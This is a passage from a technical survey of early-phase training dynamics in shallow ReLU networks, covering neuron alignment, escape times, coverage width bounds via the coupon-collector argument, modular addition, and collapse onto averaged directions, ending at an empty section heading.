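The neuron's size is $\|w\|=\varepsilon\cosh u$. Once $|u|$ is large, $\log\|w\|$ grows at rate $|\Phi(\omega)|$, so the neurons that correlate best with the labels grow fastest.

Some authors instead give each output weight a random sign and a magnitude equal to the norm of the neuron's hidden weight vector. Then $|a|=\|w\|$ at all times, the sign stays fixed, and the direction follows gradient ascent or descent at full speed. If a neuron has a positive output weight and starts where $\Phi$ is negative, it shrinks while its direction moves uphill, then grows once $\Phi$ becomes positive.

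The simplest example is the linear teacher $y=\theta_\star\cdot x$, for which $\Phi(\omega)=\tfrac12\,\theta_\star\cdot\omega$ has its only maximum at $\theta_\star$ and its only minimum at $-\theta_\star$. At full speed, the alignment $\alpha=\omega\cdot\theta_\star$ of a positive neuron follows $d\alpha/dt=\tfrac12(1-\alpha^2)$. If the neuron starts perpendicular to $\theta_\star$, then $\alpha=\tanh(t/2)$, which reaches 0.96 at $t=4$. Tsikouras and colleagues observed this behavior in a network of 1,000 neurons trained by stochastic gradient descent on 2,000 examples with two-dimensional inputs. The hidden directions first moved toward $\theta_\star$ or $-\theta_\star$, depending on the sign of the output weight, while the loss hardly changed.

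### Gaussian clusters with a cubic target

A target with many features gives $\Phi$ many peaks, and proving specialization requires showing that none of them is a mixture of features. Abedsoltan and colleagues show this for their $K$ overlapping clusters. The means $\mu_c$ and predictive directions $v_c$ are all orthonormal. Let $b_c=\omega\cdot\mu_c$ and $\rho_c=\omega\cdot v_c$ be the neuron's coordinates, whose squares sum to 1.

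For inputs from cluster $c$, the neuron's weighted sum $\omega\cdot x$ equals $b_c$ plus a standard Gaussian that has correlation $\rho_c$ with the input's coordinate along $v_c$, on which the label depends. Since the label is a degree-3 Hermite polynomial, only the degree-3 part of the neuron's response correlates with it, and this gives a factor $\rho_c^3$. The remaining one-dimensional integral is $\mathbb{E}[h_3(z)\,\varphi(b_c+z)]=-b_c\,g(b_c)/\sqrt6$, where $g$ is the standard Gaussian density. Averaging over clusters gives

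$$\Phi(\omega)=-\frac{1}{K\sqrt6}\sum_{c=1}^{K} b_c\,g(b_c)\,\rho_c^3 .$$

A cluster contributes only if the neuron has a component along both the cluster's mean and its predictive direction. The factor $b_c$ appears because the ReLU's degree-3 coefficient is zero, and only a shifted input can compensate for that.

At a maximum, a neuron with a positive output weight has no component along a mean $\mu_c$ unless it also has one along $v_c$, since that component would use up length without adding correlation. If the neuron has components along the predictive directions of two clusters, each contributes in proportion to $(\rho_c^2)^{3/2}$. This is convex in $\rho_c^2$, so shifting squared length from one cluster to the other gains more than it loses. With $\rho_c^2=0.2$ in both clusters and equal mean components, the two cubes add up to 0.179. The sum rises to 0.196 with a split of 0.3 and 0.1,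 and to 0.253 with all 0.4 in one cluster. An exactly balanced mixture has zero slope, but any small excess in one cluster grows, so the mixture is a saddle and only one-cluster directions can be local maxima.

Within a single cluster, the task is to maximize $t\,g(t)\,(1-t^2)^{3/2}$, where $t$ is the size of the mean component. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t^4-5t^2+1=0$, so $t\approx0.457$. Neurons with positive output weights therefore end at $\pm(0.890\,v_c-0.457\,\mu_c)$ for some cluster $c$, and neurons with negative output weights end at $\pm(0.890\,v_c+0.457\,\mu_c)$. At a balanced mixture of two clusters, $|\Phi|$ is $0.025/K$, about half its maximum of $0.047/K$.

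The saddles far outnumber the maxima. Each set of clusters and choice of signs has at most one critical point with positive correlation, which allows up to $3^K-1$ critical points in total. With 25 clusters, that is up to about 847 billion, of which only 50 are maxima. Random starts still avoid the saddles. $\Phi$ keeps rising along the path and cannot exceed its maximum, so its slope must go to zero. Since there are only finitely many critical points, the neuron converges to one of them. At least one direction leads away from each saddle, so the starting points that flow exactly into it form a set of lower dimension than the sphere. A uniformly random start has probability zero of lying on any of these sets.

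That argument doesn't establish how fast a neuron moves. A neuron that starts very close to such a set stays near the saddle for a long time, which grows with the logarithm of one over the starting distance. A tracking argument that covers every neuron must therefore extend over the time these slow neurons take to leave.

The proof depends on the cubic target. If the label is instead $h_2$ of the same coordinate, the sum becomes $\frac{1}{K\sqrt2}\sum_c g(b_c)\,\rho_c^2$. This sum reaches its maximum only when every mean component is zero, and all combinations of the predictive directions then give the same value, so the objective for an isolated neuron does not favor one cluster over a mixture.

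A neuron aligned with one cluster can also respond to other clusters. The clusters in the theorem overlap heavily, with a spread of 1 in every direction around means of length 1. A neuron at $0.890\,v_c+0.457\,\mu_c$ is active on 68% of the inputs from its own cluster and 50% of the inputs from other clusters, while a neuron at $0.890\,v_c-0.457\,\mu_c$ is active on only 32% of the inputs from its own cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues measure selective firing separately, in experiments with tighter clusters whose spread along the mean coordinates is 0.125. In these experiments, about 66% of the specialized ReLU neurons had more than half of their total squared activation on their own cluster.

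### How long alignment takes

Suppose the target has a single feature direction $v$ and information exponent $k$, and the activation has a nonzero coefficient of the same sign at degree $k$. For a small alignment $\alpha=\omega\cdot v$, the correlation $\Phi$ is proportional to $\alpha^k$, so its slope is proportional to $\alpha^{k-1}$. If $|a|=\|w\|$, the output weight is positive, and the unit of time absorbs the constant, then

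$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\alpha^{k-1}.$$

Dividing by $\alpha^{k-1}$ and integrating from a positive starting value $\alpha_0$ up to 1 gives the escape time

$$t=\frac{\alpha_0^{\,2-k}-1}{k-2}\quad(k\ne2),\qquad t=\log\frac1{\alpha_0}\quad(k=2).$$

| Exponent $k$ | Time from $\alpha_0=0.01$ | Time from $\alpha_0=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 49 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 1,250 |

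The equation leaves out the slowdown as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which adds a time that barely depends on $\alpha_0$.

Doubling the initial alignment saves 0.7 units of time when $k=2$ and divides the time by four when $k=4$. When $k=4$, most of the time passes near the start. A neuron that begins at 0.01 takes 5,000 units to align, including 3,750 to reach 0.02 and only about 50 to go from 0.1 to 1. By the time a neuron that began at 0.02 has aligned, the one that began at 0.01 has only reached 0.0115. With $k=2$, both alignments grow by the same factor, so the slower neuron is already at 0.5 when the faster one finishes.

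The difference in size is even larger. In these units the logarithm of a neuron's size grows at rate $\alpha^k/k$. Dividing this by $d\alpha/dt$ gives $\alpha/k$, so the logarithm increases by at most $1/(2k)$ during alignment. For $k=4$, a neuron therefore grows by only about 13% before it aligns, however long alignment takes. Afterwards its size grows exponentially at rate ¼, so a neuron with initial size $10^{-6}$ reaches size 1 in about 55 units of time. The neuron whose alignment began at 0.02 therefore makes the network's output significant at around $t=1{,}305$, when the other neuron's alignment is still below 0.012. The isolated equations predict that the slower neuron will align at $t=5{,}000$, but they stop being valid long before that.

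A weak signal prolongs the initial waiting period but also keeps all the neurons small during it, so a long wait does not by itself require an exponentially small $\varepsilon$. The difficulty is that the neurons with the best initializations end the period of independence for all the others. An argument for a high-exponent target can therefore rely on isolated dynamics for those neurons, but not for typical ones.

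Starting the output weights at zero makes the wait much longer, because $|\tanh(u)|$ is then small as well. For $k=4$ and $\alpha_0=0.01$, solving both equations together gives a wait of about 1.6 million units instead of 5,000. The cluster example also behaves like $k=4$ near a random start, even though its target has degree 3, because each cluster's contribution $b_c\rho_c^3$ is a product of four small factors.

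From the typical starting overlap of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.01 for 10,000-dimensional inputs, the escape time is about $d^{(k-2)/2}/(k-2)$ for $k\ge3$ and $\tfrac12\log d$ for $k=2$. For gradient flow in the wide network they study, Glasgow and colleagues give a time of order $d^{k/2}$ for exponents of at least 4, which is longer by a factor of $d$ but still polynomial in the dimension. The order $d^{k-1}$ for single-pass training is a number of steps rather than a continuous time. Each step uses a noisy sample, so the step size must be about $d^{-k/2}$ to keep the noise from overwhelming the weak signal. Dividing $d^{(k-2)/2}$ by this step size gives $d^{k-1}$ steps.

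### Early alignment on a finite dataset

With $n$ training points instead of a distribution, the correlation becomes $\Phi(\omega)=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,\varphi(\omega\cdot x_i)$. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) showed in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* that small neurons then gather around a few directions that depend only on the data.

Each neuron is active on some training points and inactive on the others. The weight vectors with the same active points form a cone, which Maennel and colleagues call a sector. Within a sector, $\Phi$ is linear, and every neuron with a positive output weight turns toward the same vector $D$, the sum of $y_i x_i over the active points$. If $D$ lies inside the sector, the neuron's direction converges to that of $D$. Otherwise, the neuron moves toward the boundary, where it may stop or cross into a sector with a different $D$. Neurons with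 negative output weights turn toward $-D$ in the same way.

For example, take the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on both. If both labels are 1, then $D=(1,1)$ and the neuron ends up halfway between the two inputs. If the second label is −1, then $D=(1,-1)$. The neuron turns until it becomes inactive on the second input and ends up at $(1,0)$. With these labels, a neuron with a negative output weight ends up at $(0,1)$.

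The number of possible final directions does not depend on the network's width. In $d$ dimensions there are at most on the order of $n^d$ sectors, and Maennel and colleagues found that far fewer contain a final direction. They also proved that, as the starting weights go to zero, the trained network converges to one of finitely many functions determined by the data. When the inputs lie on a line, each of these functions has at most $2n+1$ kinks. They trained a network of around 200 hidden neurons on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Small starting weights usually produced straight lines between the points, while larger ones produced more complicated curves. In one-dimensional examples, the kinks moved and lined up while the loss stayed nearly constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

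In the limit of infinitely small initial weights, the neurons can end up pointing in too few directions to fit the data. If all labels are positive and the inputs lie in the unit ball, only the sector in which every point is active contains a final direction, so the whole network behaves like a single neuron. Maennel and colleagues note that with small but realistic weights, some neurons are still in other sectors when the first phase ends, and these can grow later.

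Later work has made the alignment argument more precise. Chou and colleagues point out that if their counterpart of $\Phi$ has few critical points, the network is close to a sum of a few ReLUs in this phase. In their two-dimensional illustration, every neuron points in one of three directions after 3,000 steps of gradient descent. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves early alignment for orthogonal training inputs. As in the two-point example, neurons quickly become inactive on points whose labels differ in sign from their output weights. The network then splits into two parts according to the sign of the output weights, and each part is active only on points whose labels have that sign.

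### Frequencies in modular addition

Features can also be frequencies instead of single directions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in networks that learn to add two numbers $x$ and $y$ modulo a prime $p$. Each neuron has one input weight $\theta[j]$ and one output weight $\xi[j]$ for every number $j$ from 0 to $p-1$. It adds $\xi[j]\,\varphi(\theta[x]+\theta[y])$ to the score of each candidate answer $j$. The scores pass through a softmax, so with small weights the neurons decouple as in other classification problems.

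Any list of $p$ weights is a constant plus a sum of cosine waves with frequencies $k=1,\dots,(p-1)/2$. Let $A_k$ and $\gamma_k$ be the magnitude and phase of frequency $k$ in a neuron's input weights, $B_k$ and $\psi_k$ the corresponding values in its output weights, and $\delta_k=2\gamma_k-\psi_k$ the phase mismatch. For the activation $\varphi(t)=t^2$, which He and colleagues use in their main proofs, the isolated equations are approximately

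$$\frac{dA_k}{dt}=2pA_kB_k\cos\delta_k,\qquad \frac{dB_k}{dt}=pA_k^2\cos\delta_k,\qquad \frac{d\delta_k}{dt}=-p\Big(4B_k-\frac{A_k^2}{B_k}\Big)\sin\delta_k .$$

Both the neurons and the frequencies within each neuron evolve independently. If a frequency's two magnitudes start equal, its mismatch moves toward zero, and both magnitudes grow once the mismatch is small. When the phases are aligned, the growth rate is quadratic in the magnitudes, as in the escape equation for $k=3$, so a frequency with a moderate head start soon becomes much larger than the rest. He et al. prove that if all frequencies start with the same magnitude $\varepsilon$, the one with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate with high probability within a time of order $(\log p)/(p\varepsilon)$, up to further logarithmic factors.

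If $A_k$ and $B_k$ both start at $\varepsilon$, then $R(2R^2-1)\sin\delta_k$ stays constant, where $R=B_k/\varepsilon$ and $\delta_k$ is the phase mismatch. $B_k$ therefore grows by a factor of only 3.7 as the mismatch falls from 90 degrees to about half a degree. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the phases align while the neuron's output is still negligible.

A single aligned neuron cannot solve the task. With $\omega_k=2\pi k/p$, its contribution to the score of answer $j$ is proportional to

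$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos\big(\omega_k(x+y-j)\big)+2\cos(\omega_k j+2\gamma)+\cos\big(\omega_k(x+y+j)+4\gamma\big)\Big].$$

The first cosine in the brackets peaks at the correct answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase $\gamma$, and they cancel when summed over the neurons that share a frequency if $\sum e^{2i\gamma}$ and $\sum e^{4i\gamma}$ are both zero. This takes at least three neurons per frequency, for example with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees.

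He and colleagues prove that a set of neurons solves the task if it has this phase balance, every frequency appears equally often, and all the neurons have the same scale. For $p=23$, which has 11 frequencies, 33 neurons can meet these conditions. The combined score has its highest peak at $x+y$ and false peaks half as high at $2x$ and $2y$. For $3+5$ modulo 23, the correct peak is at 8 and the false ones are at 6 and 10. With large enough weights, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the correct answer.

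Random initialization achieves this balance only approximately. Uniformly random phases stay uniform after alignment in the infinite-width limit, but with $N$ neurons per frequency, the terms that should cancel typically leave a remainder of about $1/\sqrt N$ of their total size without cancellation. He et al. trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs for $p=23$, which gives about 47 neurons per frequency and a remainder of about 15%. Every neuron ended with one dominant frequency and matching phases, and all 11 frequencies appeared.

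The squared activation is a reasonable but inexact substitute for the ReLU in this task. When He and colleagues trained with ReLU and then replaced it with $t^2$, accuracy stayed at 100%. During training, however, a ReLU neuron also picks up small components at multiples of its main frequency, and the gradient for these components falls as one over the square of the multiple. With the squared activation, a few neurons with favorable initial phases grow so fast during training that they dominate the output while the others stay small. Normalized gradient descent reduces this imbalance.

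The conditions on the full set of neurons are sufficient but not necessary. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with equal scales and varied how many of the 11 frequencies they contained. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, $3\times10^{-8}$ with eight and $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. Restricting the phases to between 0 and 72 degrees raised the loss more, to 4.82, even with all the frequencies present. A network can therefore omit some frequencies with only a modest increase in loss, but it needs a wide spread of phases within each frequency it uses.

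## How many random neurons cover every feature

An isolated neuron learns a feature only if it starts in that feature's basin of attraction, the set of starting directions that lead to the feature. To cover every feature, at least one neuron must start in each basin. The number of neurons needed depends on how large the basins are.

### The coupon-collector calculation

The coupon-collector problem is to find how many cereal boxes a collector must open to get all $K$ coupons when each box contains one at random. Here the neurons are the boxes and the features are the coupons. The analogy works because isolated neurons that start independently also end at independent features. If the neurons interacted, one neuron's final feature could depend on where the others started, and the calculation below would not apply.

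For $K$ Gaussian clusters with a cubic target, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that an isolated neuron ends at each cluster with probability $1/K$. It misses a given cluster with probability $1-1/K$, and all $m$ neurons miss it with probability $(1-1/K)^m$. The probability that at least one of the $K$ clusters goes uncovered is at most the sum of these probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{some cluster has no neuron})\;\le\;K\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^m\;\le\;K e^{-m/K}.$$

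The last step uses $1-x\le e^{-x}$. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\eta$ gives a sufficient width,

$$m\ge K\log\frac K\eta .$$

With 25 clusters and a 1% chance of failure, this is $25\log 2500\approx195.6$, so 196 neurons are enough. With 50 clusters, it is $50\log5000\approx425.9$, so 426 are enough. The required width grows slowly as the failure probability $\eta$ shrinks, because $\eta$ appears only inside the logarithm. Lowering $\eta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the width for 25 clusters from 196 to 311.

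A network needs many more random neurons than clusters to be likely to cover every cluster. With 25 clusters, 25 random neurons miss 9 clusters on average, and the probability that they cover all 25 is about 2 in 10 billion. Drawing neurons one at a time until every cluster has one takes 95 draws on average, but a network with 95 neurons misses at least one cluster 42% of the time.

A fixed number of neurons per feature is also not enough as $K$ grows. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* applies the same argument to orthogonal directions under correlation loss. It shows that a width of $(1+c)K\log K$ leaves some feature without a neuron with probability at most $K^{-c}$, but with a width of $\gamma K$ this probability does not go to zero for any constant $\gamma$. With $\gamma=3$, about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the features have no neuron.

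Some tasks, such as modular addition, need several neurons per feature. This takes only modestly more neurons than covering each feature once. For 25 clusters, 303 neurons are enough to give every cluster at least three with 99% probability.

Extra neurons require a smaller initialization scale $\varepsilon$, because the tracking error is of order $m\varepsilon^2$. Going from 196 to 426 neurons means reducing $\varepsilon$ by about a third to keep this error the same.

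### Symmetry, and basins of different sizes

The probability $1/K$ comes from symmetry. Swapping two clusters, by exchanging both their means and their predictive directions, leaves the data distribution, the target, and the uniform distribution of starting directions unchanged. The swap therefore maps one cluster's basin onto the other's, so the two basins have equal probability. Since almost every start leads to some cluster, each basin has probability $1/K$.

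This argument avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the boundaries between basins on a sphere in 50 dimensions. But it requires all clusters to have the same frequency, mean length, spread and target function. If one cluster is rarer or has a weaker signal, the proof that neurons specialize might still work, but the coverage bound would need a separate estimate of each basin's size.

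Suppose feature $c$ has a basin of probability $p_c$, and let $p$ be the smallest of these. The same steps give

$$\Pr(\text{some feature has no neuron})\le\sum_{c=1}^K(1-p_c)^m\le K e^{-pm},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac1p\log\frac K\eta$$

is enough. The rarest feature sets the width. If one of 25 features has a basin of probability 0.001 and the others share the rest equally, the formula gives 7,825 neurons instead of 196. The sum in the middle gives a sharper answer of about 4,600, because only the rare feature contributes noticeably to it. No argument can do much better, since 1,000 neurons would miss this feature 37% of the time.

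A basin also shrinks if some neurons cannot learn the feature at all. *Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses ReLU neurons with random biases and fixed random output signs. A neuron can align fully with a feature only if its Hermite coefficients have the right signs, and the paper proves that at least one neuron in eight meets this condition. If only one in eight does and the features are otherwise symmetric, $p$ falls from $1/K$ to $1/(8K)$ and the required width is eight times larger. The clusters studied by Abedsoltan and colleagues avoid this increase because each output weight starts at zero and takes whichever sign suits its neuron.

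The formula also applies when one neuron can cover many features. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) requires that each of $n$ training points with nonzero labels activate at least one neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the label. A random neuron does this for a given point with probability ¼, however many points there are. The paper proves that $4\log(n/\eta)$ neurons are enough and that at least order $\log n$ are necessary. For a million points and a 1% chance of failure, 74 neurons are enough. Covering $K$ clusters takes more neurons because each neuron ends at only one cluster, so the basins share a total probability of 1.

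### Features of unequal strength

How much a basin shrinks when its feature is weak depends on the training loss. Consider a target $\sum_c\lambda_c h_k(v_c\cdot x)$ with orthogonal feature directions, strengths $\lambda_c>0$ and information exponent $k\ge3$. A student neuron with the same activation trains on the correlation loss and keeps length 1. Normalization shrinks all of its overlaps $\alpha_c=\omega\cdot v_c$ at the same relative rate, so it cancels from the ratio of any two. For features $i$ and $j$ with positive overlaps,

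$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}=k\big(\lambda_i\alpha_i^{k-2}-\lambda_j\alpha_j^{k-2}\big).$$

The neuron aligns with the feature that has the largest value of $\lambda_c\alpha_c^{k-2}$ at the start, because that feature keeps its lead. If all features have equal strength, this is the one with the largest initial overlap. When $k=4$, a feature with a quarter of another's strength needs twice the initial overlap for the neuron to align with it. With only two features, about 30% of random neurons meet this condition, so the weaker feature is still easy to cover.

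The competition gets much harder with many features. Random overlaps are approximately Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest of $K$ such overlaps is about $\sqrt{2\log K}/\sqrt d$. If the strongest features are $r$ times as strong as the weakest, the weakest must exceed this maximum by a factor of $r^{1/(k-2)}$. The Gaussian tail gives this a probability of about

$$\exp\!\big(-r^{2/(k-2)}\log K\big)=K^{-r^{2/(k-2)}},$$

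up to constants and logarithmic factors. The required width is roughly the inverse of this probability. For 100 features, it has the following order of magnitude:

| Information exponent | Equal strengths | Weakest feature half as strong | Weakest feature a quarter as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | $10^8$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 4 | 100 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| 6 | 100 | 700 | $10^4$ |

A higher exponent slows alignment but makes weak features easier to cover, because a small advantage in initial overlap then makes up for a larger disadvantage in strength.

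Oko and colleagues prove a bound with this exponent for layer-wise training with the correlation loss. Their full width is $K^{C+1/2}$ divided by the target error, up to logarithmic factors, where $C=r^{2/(k-2)}$. The factor $K^C$ comes from requiring the random neurons to cover every feature. The rest is the number of neurons that must align with each feature, because the one-dimensional functions in the target are unknown and the network must build each from several neurons.

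*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this requirement as a width of at least $K^{c/\lambda_{\min}}$ for some constant $c$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength and the squared strengths sum to 1. This matches the formula above when $k=4$ and the strongest feature has constant strength. However, this width is far larger than needed for equal strengths, where $\lambda_{\min}=1/\sqrt K$ but $C=1$.

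In the same paper, Ren and colleagues show that training both layers together avoids this problem. With single-pass stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss, a width of order $K\log K is enough even when the strengths are very unequal. To recover only the $K_*$ strongest features, the width can be of order $K_*\log K_*$, apart from a term that grows only like $\log K$. Because learned features disappear from the residual, a weak feature needs only one unused neuron with a good overlap, and that neuron no longer has to align more with the weak feature than with all the strong ones.

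The improvement therefore depends on interaction between neurons, so isolated-neuron dynamics cannot reproduce it. The two widths are also not directly comparable, because the student in Ren and colleagues' proof uses the teacher's activation and needs only one neuron per feature.

The order $K\log K$ describes very large problems. For 100 features and a failure probability of order 1%, the explicit conditions in the proof require about 330 million neurons, mostly because of a condition that stops mattering as $K$ grows. They also require the input dimension to be at least of order $K^{24}$. The theorem shows that the exponential dependence on the strength ratio is not inherent to gradient descent, but it doesn't predict the width a practical network needs.

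### Why covering directions is much harder

Relatively few random neurons can cover every feature because a neuron only has to start in the right basin, and training then turns it toward the feature. Far more neurons would be needed if one had to start close to each feature. In $d$ dimensions, the probability that a random direction has at least a fraction $s$ of its squared length in a given plane is $(1-s)^{(d-2)/2}$. With 25 clusters in 50 dimensions, a random neuron starts in a given cluster's basin with probability 0.04, but it has an alignment of at least 0.9 with the plane of that cluster's mean and predictive direction with probability only $0.19^{24}$, or about $5\times10^{-18}$.

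The analysis in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) requires a student neuron within an angle $\gamma$ of each of $r$ teacher neurons at initialization. To achieve this with failure probability $\delta$, the paper gives a bound of order $r\gamma^{-d}\log(1/\delta)$ random neurons, which is exponential in the dimension $d$ even though there are only $r$ directions to find.

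Covering every direction on the sphere is at least as hard. In 50 dimensions, directions with an overlap of 0.9 or more with a given neuron make up about $1.3\times10^{-19}$ of the sphere, so a network would need at least $7\times10^{18}$ neurons to have one that close to every direction. Some theorems about infinitely wide networks assume that neurons start in all directions, and a network of practical width cannot approximate this condition when $d$ is large.

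The $K\log K$ count avoids this problem because an isolated neuron can end up in only finitely many places, and the basins of those places together fill the sphere.

### What coverage guarantees

If coverage holds and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, at some early time every cluster has a neuron whose alignment with the cluster's plane is at least $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the chosen tolerance. For an alignment of at least 0.9, $\delta$ is about 0.44. Both the time and how small $\varepsilon$ must be can depend on the random draw.

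Coverage does not imply a low loss, because the network's output is still close to zero at that time. Later training cannot bring the error to zero, however many neurons there are, because a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, and the best prediction for the cubic target does not. Abedsoltan and colleagues' result about accurate prediction assumes instead that the means identify the clusters exactly, the target function is bounded, and the network is the best fit to the data within a limit on its weights. It shows that a good specialized network exists and that a polynomial number of examples is enough to fit one, but not that gradient descent finds it.

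Coverage also doesn't determine neuron sizes. Two neurons aligned with different clusters can have very different output weights, and fitting the labels may require a different ratio. One neuron per cluster doesn't provide every direction the network might need, because each cluster has four possible final directions. When $K=25$, all 100 directions are equally likely by symmetry, and covering all of them with 99% probability takes 922 neurons.

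A neuron aligned with one cluster may also fire for others, so Abedsoltan and colleagues measure alignment and firing separately in trained networks.

### Specialization in trained networks

Abedsoltan and colleagues' main experiment uses 25 equally frequent clusters in 60 dimensions. Each cluster has its own coordinate for its mean and another for its predictive direction, which leaves ten irrelevant coordinates. The labels depend on the predictive coordinate through $h_2$ in nine clusters, $h_3$ in seven, a hyperbolic tangent in six and a sine in three. The networks have 4,096 hidden neurons with biases, and each hidden weight vector starts at length about 0.001. They train the networks on 500,000 examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and keep the version with the lowest validation error.

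A neuron counts as specialized if its weight vector's alignment with one cluster's plane is at least 0.9. The percentages cover only active neurons, the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. A neuron's importance is the length of its input weight vector times the size of its output weight. The firing measure is the share of a neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that fires equally on all clusters would score 0.04. The table shows averages over three runs. It includes two gated activations, ReGLU and SwiGLU, which multiply a nonlinear function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum.

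| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized share of active neurons | Average firing share on own cluster | Specialized neurons with firing share above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 72% |

The ReLU network has about 610 specialized neurons and the GELU network about 335, but the GELU network's are a much larger share of its active neurons because the ReLU network has nine times as many active neurons. The GELU neurons also fire less selectively, and fewer than half of the specialized ones get most of their activation from their own cluster. Greater alignment therefore does not always come with more selective firing.

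Chance does not explain the alignment. Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the directions of the active neurons' weights 5,000 times per network, keeping the total weight on the mean coordinates and on the predictive coordinates fixed. No randomized neuron reached an alignment of 0.9. For ReLU, 0.02% of the randomized neurons reached a looser threshold of 0.7, compared with 32% of the active neurons after training.

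Neurons also specialize when the directions are not orthogonal. With 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, 22% of active ReLU neurons and 75% of active GELU neurons specialized. Of the specialized ReLU neurons, 99.5% had a firing share above one half.

These experiments show that ordinary training on clustered data can produce specialized neurons, even with activations and data that the theorem does not cover. They are much weaker evidence about how this happens. The theorem predicts that every neuron aligns with one cluster early in training, but 84% of the active ReLU neurons were not specialized at the end. By then the networks had fitted most of the signal (the ReLU network's test error was 0.054, compared with a label variance of about 0.79), so training had gone far beyond the period in which the output is negligible. Measurements at the end cannot show whether the unspecialized neurons never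 specialized or did so early and then turned away.

The coverage bound is also untested. All the networks have 4,096 neurons, 21 times the 196 that the bound requires for 25 clusters, so they can't show whether coverage starts to fail near the predicted width. The percentage of specialized neurons doesn't show how they are distributed among the clusters, and symmetry no longer guarantees each cluster an equal share because the clusters use different target functions.

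The mixture of target functions also matters because the sine and the hyperbolic tangent both have information exponent 1, and near a random start their degree-1 signal is much stronger than the signals from $h_2$ and $h_3$. Under gradient flow, an isolated ReLU neuron in this experiment would therefore turn toward roughly the average of nine predictive directions, or its opposite. That average has an alignment of only about ⅓ with any single cluster's plane. The equations for isolated neurons therefore predict no specialization here, so something they leave out, such as interaction between neurons or the use of Adam, must have aligned the specialized neurons that Abedsoltan and colleagues found.

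## When neurons collapse onto an average direction

Adding random neurons helps only if each feature has its own basin of attraction. For some targets, no feature has one, because isolated neurons all turn toward one direction that mixes the features, wherever they start. A wider network then only contains more copies of that mixture.

The two-ReLU teacher of Li and colleagues, with standard Gaussian inputs, is a minimal example. Its neurons have unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ separated by an angle $\alpha$. Every output weight in the teacher and student is fixed at 1, so training changes only the hidden weights.

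### Why isolated neurons end at the bisector

Li and colleagues prove that, with two teacher neurons $v_1$ and $v_2$ and student neurons of length 1, the correlation loss has a single minimum, where every student neuron points along the bisector $\bar v=(v_1+v_2)/\|v_1+v_2\|$. This holds for any number of student neurons and for angles between the teacher neurons of up to about 127.5°, the solution of $\tan(\alpha/2)=\pi-\alpha/2$. It also holds for more than two teacher neurons if every pair forms the same angle of at most 90°. With 25 orthogonal teacher neurons, every student neuron at the minimum points along the teachers' average direction, which has an alignment of only 0.2 with each teacher neuron.

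The width makes no difference because the correlation loss has one term per neuron, and all the terms have the same minimum. For two teacher neurons at up to 90°, the target term also turns a neuron toward the bisector from every starting direction except the exact opposite, $-\bar v$. The basin probability $p$ is therefore zero, so the coverage bound $Ke^{-pm}$ is uninformative at any width $m$.

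The result follows from how strongly two ReLU neurons correlate. For unit vectors $w$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(v\cdot x)]=\frac{(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{2\pi},$$

which is 0.500 at 0°, 0.378 at 45° and 0.159 at 90°. If the teacher neurons are at right angles, a student neuron along $v_1$ has a total correlation of $0.500+0.159=0.659$ with the target. A neuron along the bisector has $0.378+0.378=0.755$. Turning from the bisector to $v_1$ raises one correlation by 0.122 but lowers the other by 0.219.

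The Hermite expansion shows why the average does better. The degree-1 part of any target is a linear function $u\cdot x$ with $u=\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$, so it depends on $x$ along a single direction, however many features the target has. Here $u=\tfrac12(v_1+v_2)$. Giving the teacher neurons unequal output weights changes the direction of $u$ but doesn't add a second direction.

Along the splitting direction $v_\Delta=(v_1-v_2)/\|v_1-v_2\|$, the signal starts only at degree 2. When $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 90° apart, the degree-1 signal pulls a unit-length neuron toward their bisector with strength 0.354. The degree-2 signal pulls it along the splitting direction with strength 0.159 times its current overlap with that direction. In 100 dimensions, a randomly oriented neuron has an overlap of about 0.1, so the pull toward the bisector is about 22 times as strong.

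The higher degrees do not offset this later. At 90°, the degree-1 part of the correlation is 0.104 larger at the bisector than at $v_1$, and the degree-2 part is the same at both. The parts of degree 3 and above are together only 0.007 larger at $v_1$.

Above 127.5°, the bisector is no longer a local minimum, but isolated neurons still do not align exactly with the teacher neurons. At 140°, Li and colleagues' slope formula gives minima about 53° on either side of the bisector, while the teacher neurons lie 70° on either side.

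### When isolated neurons do separate

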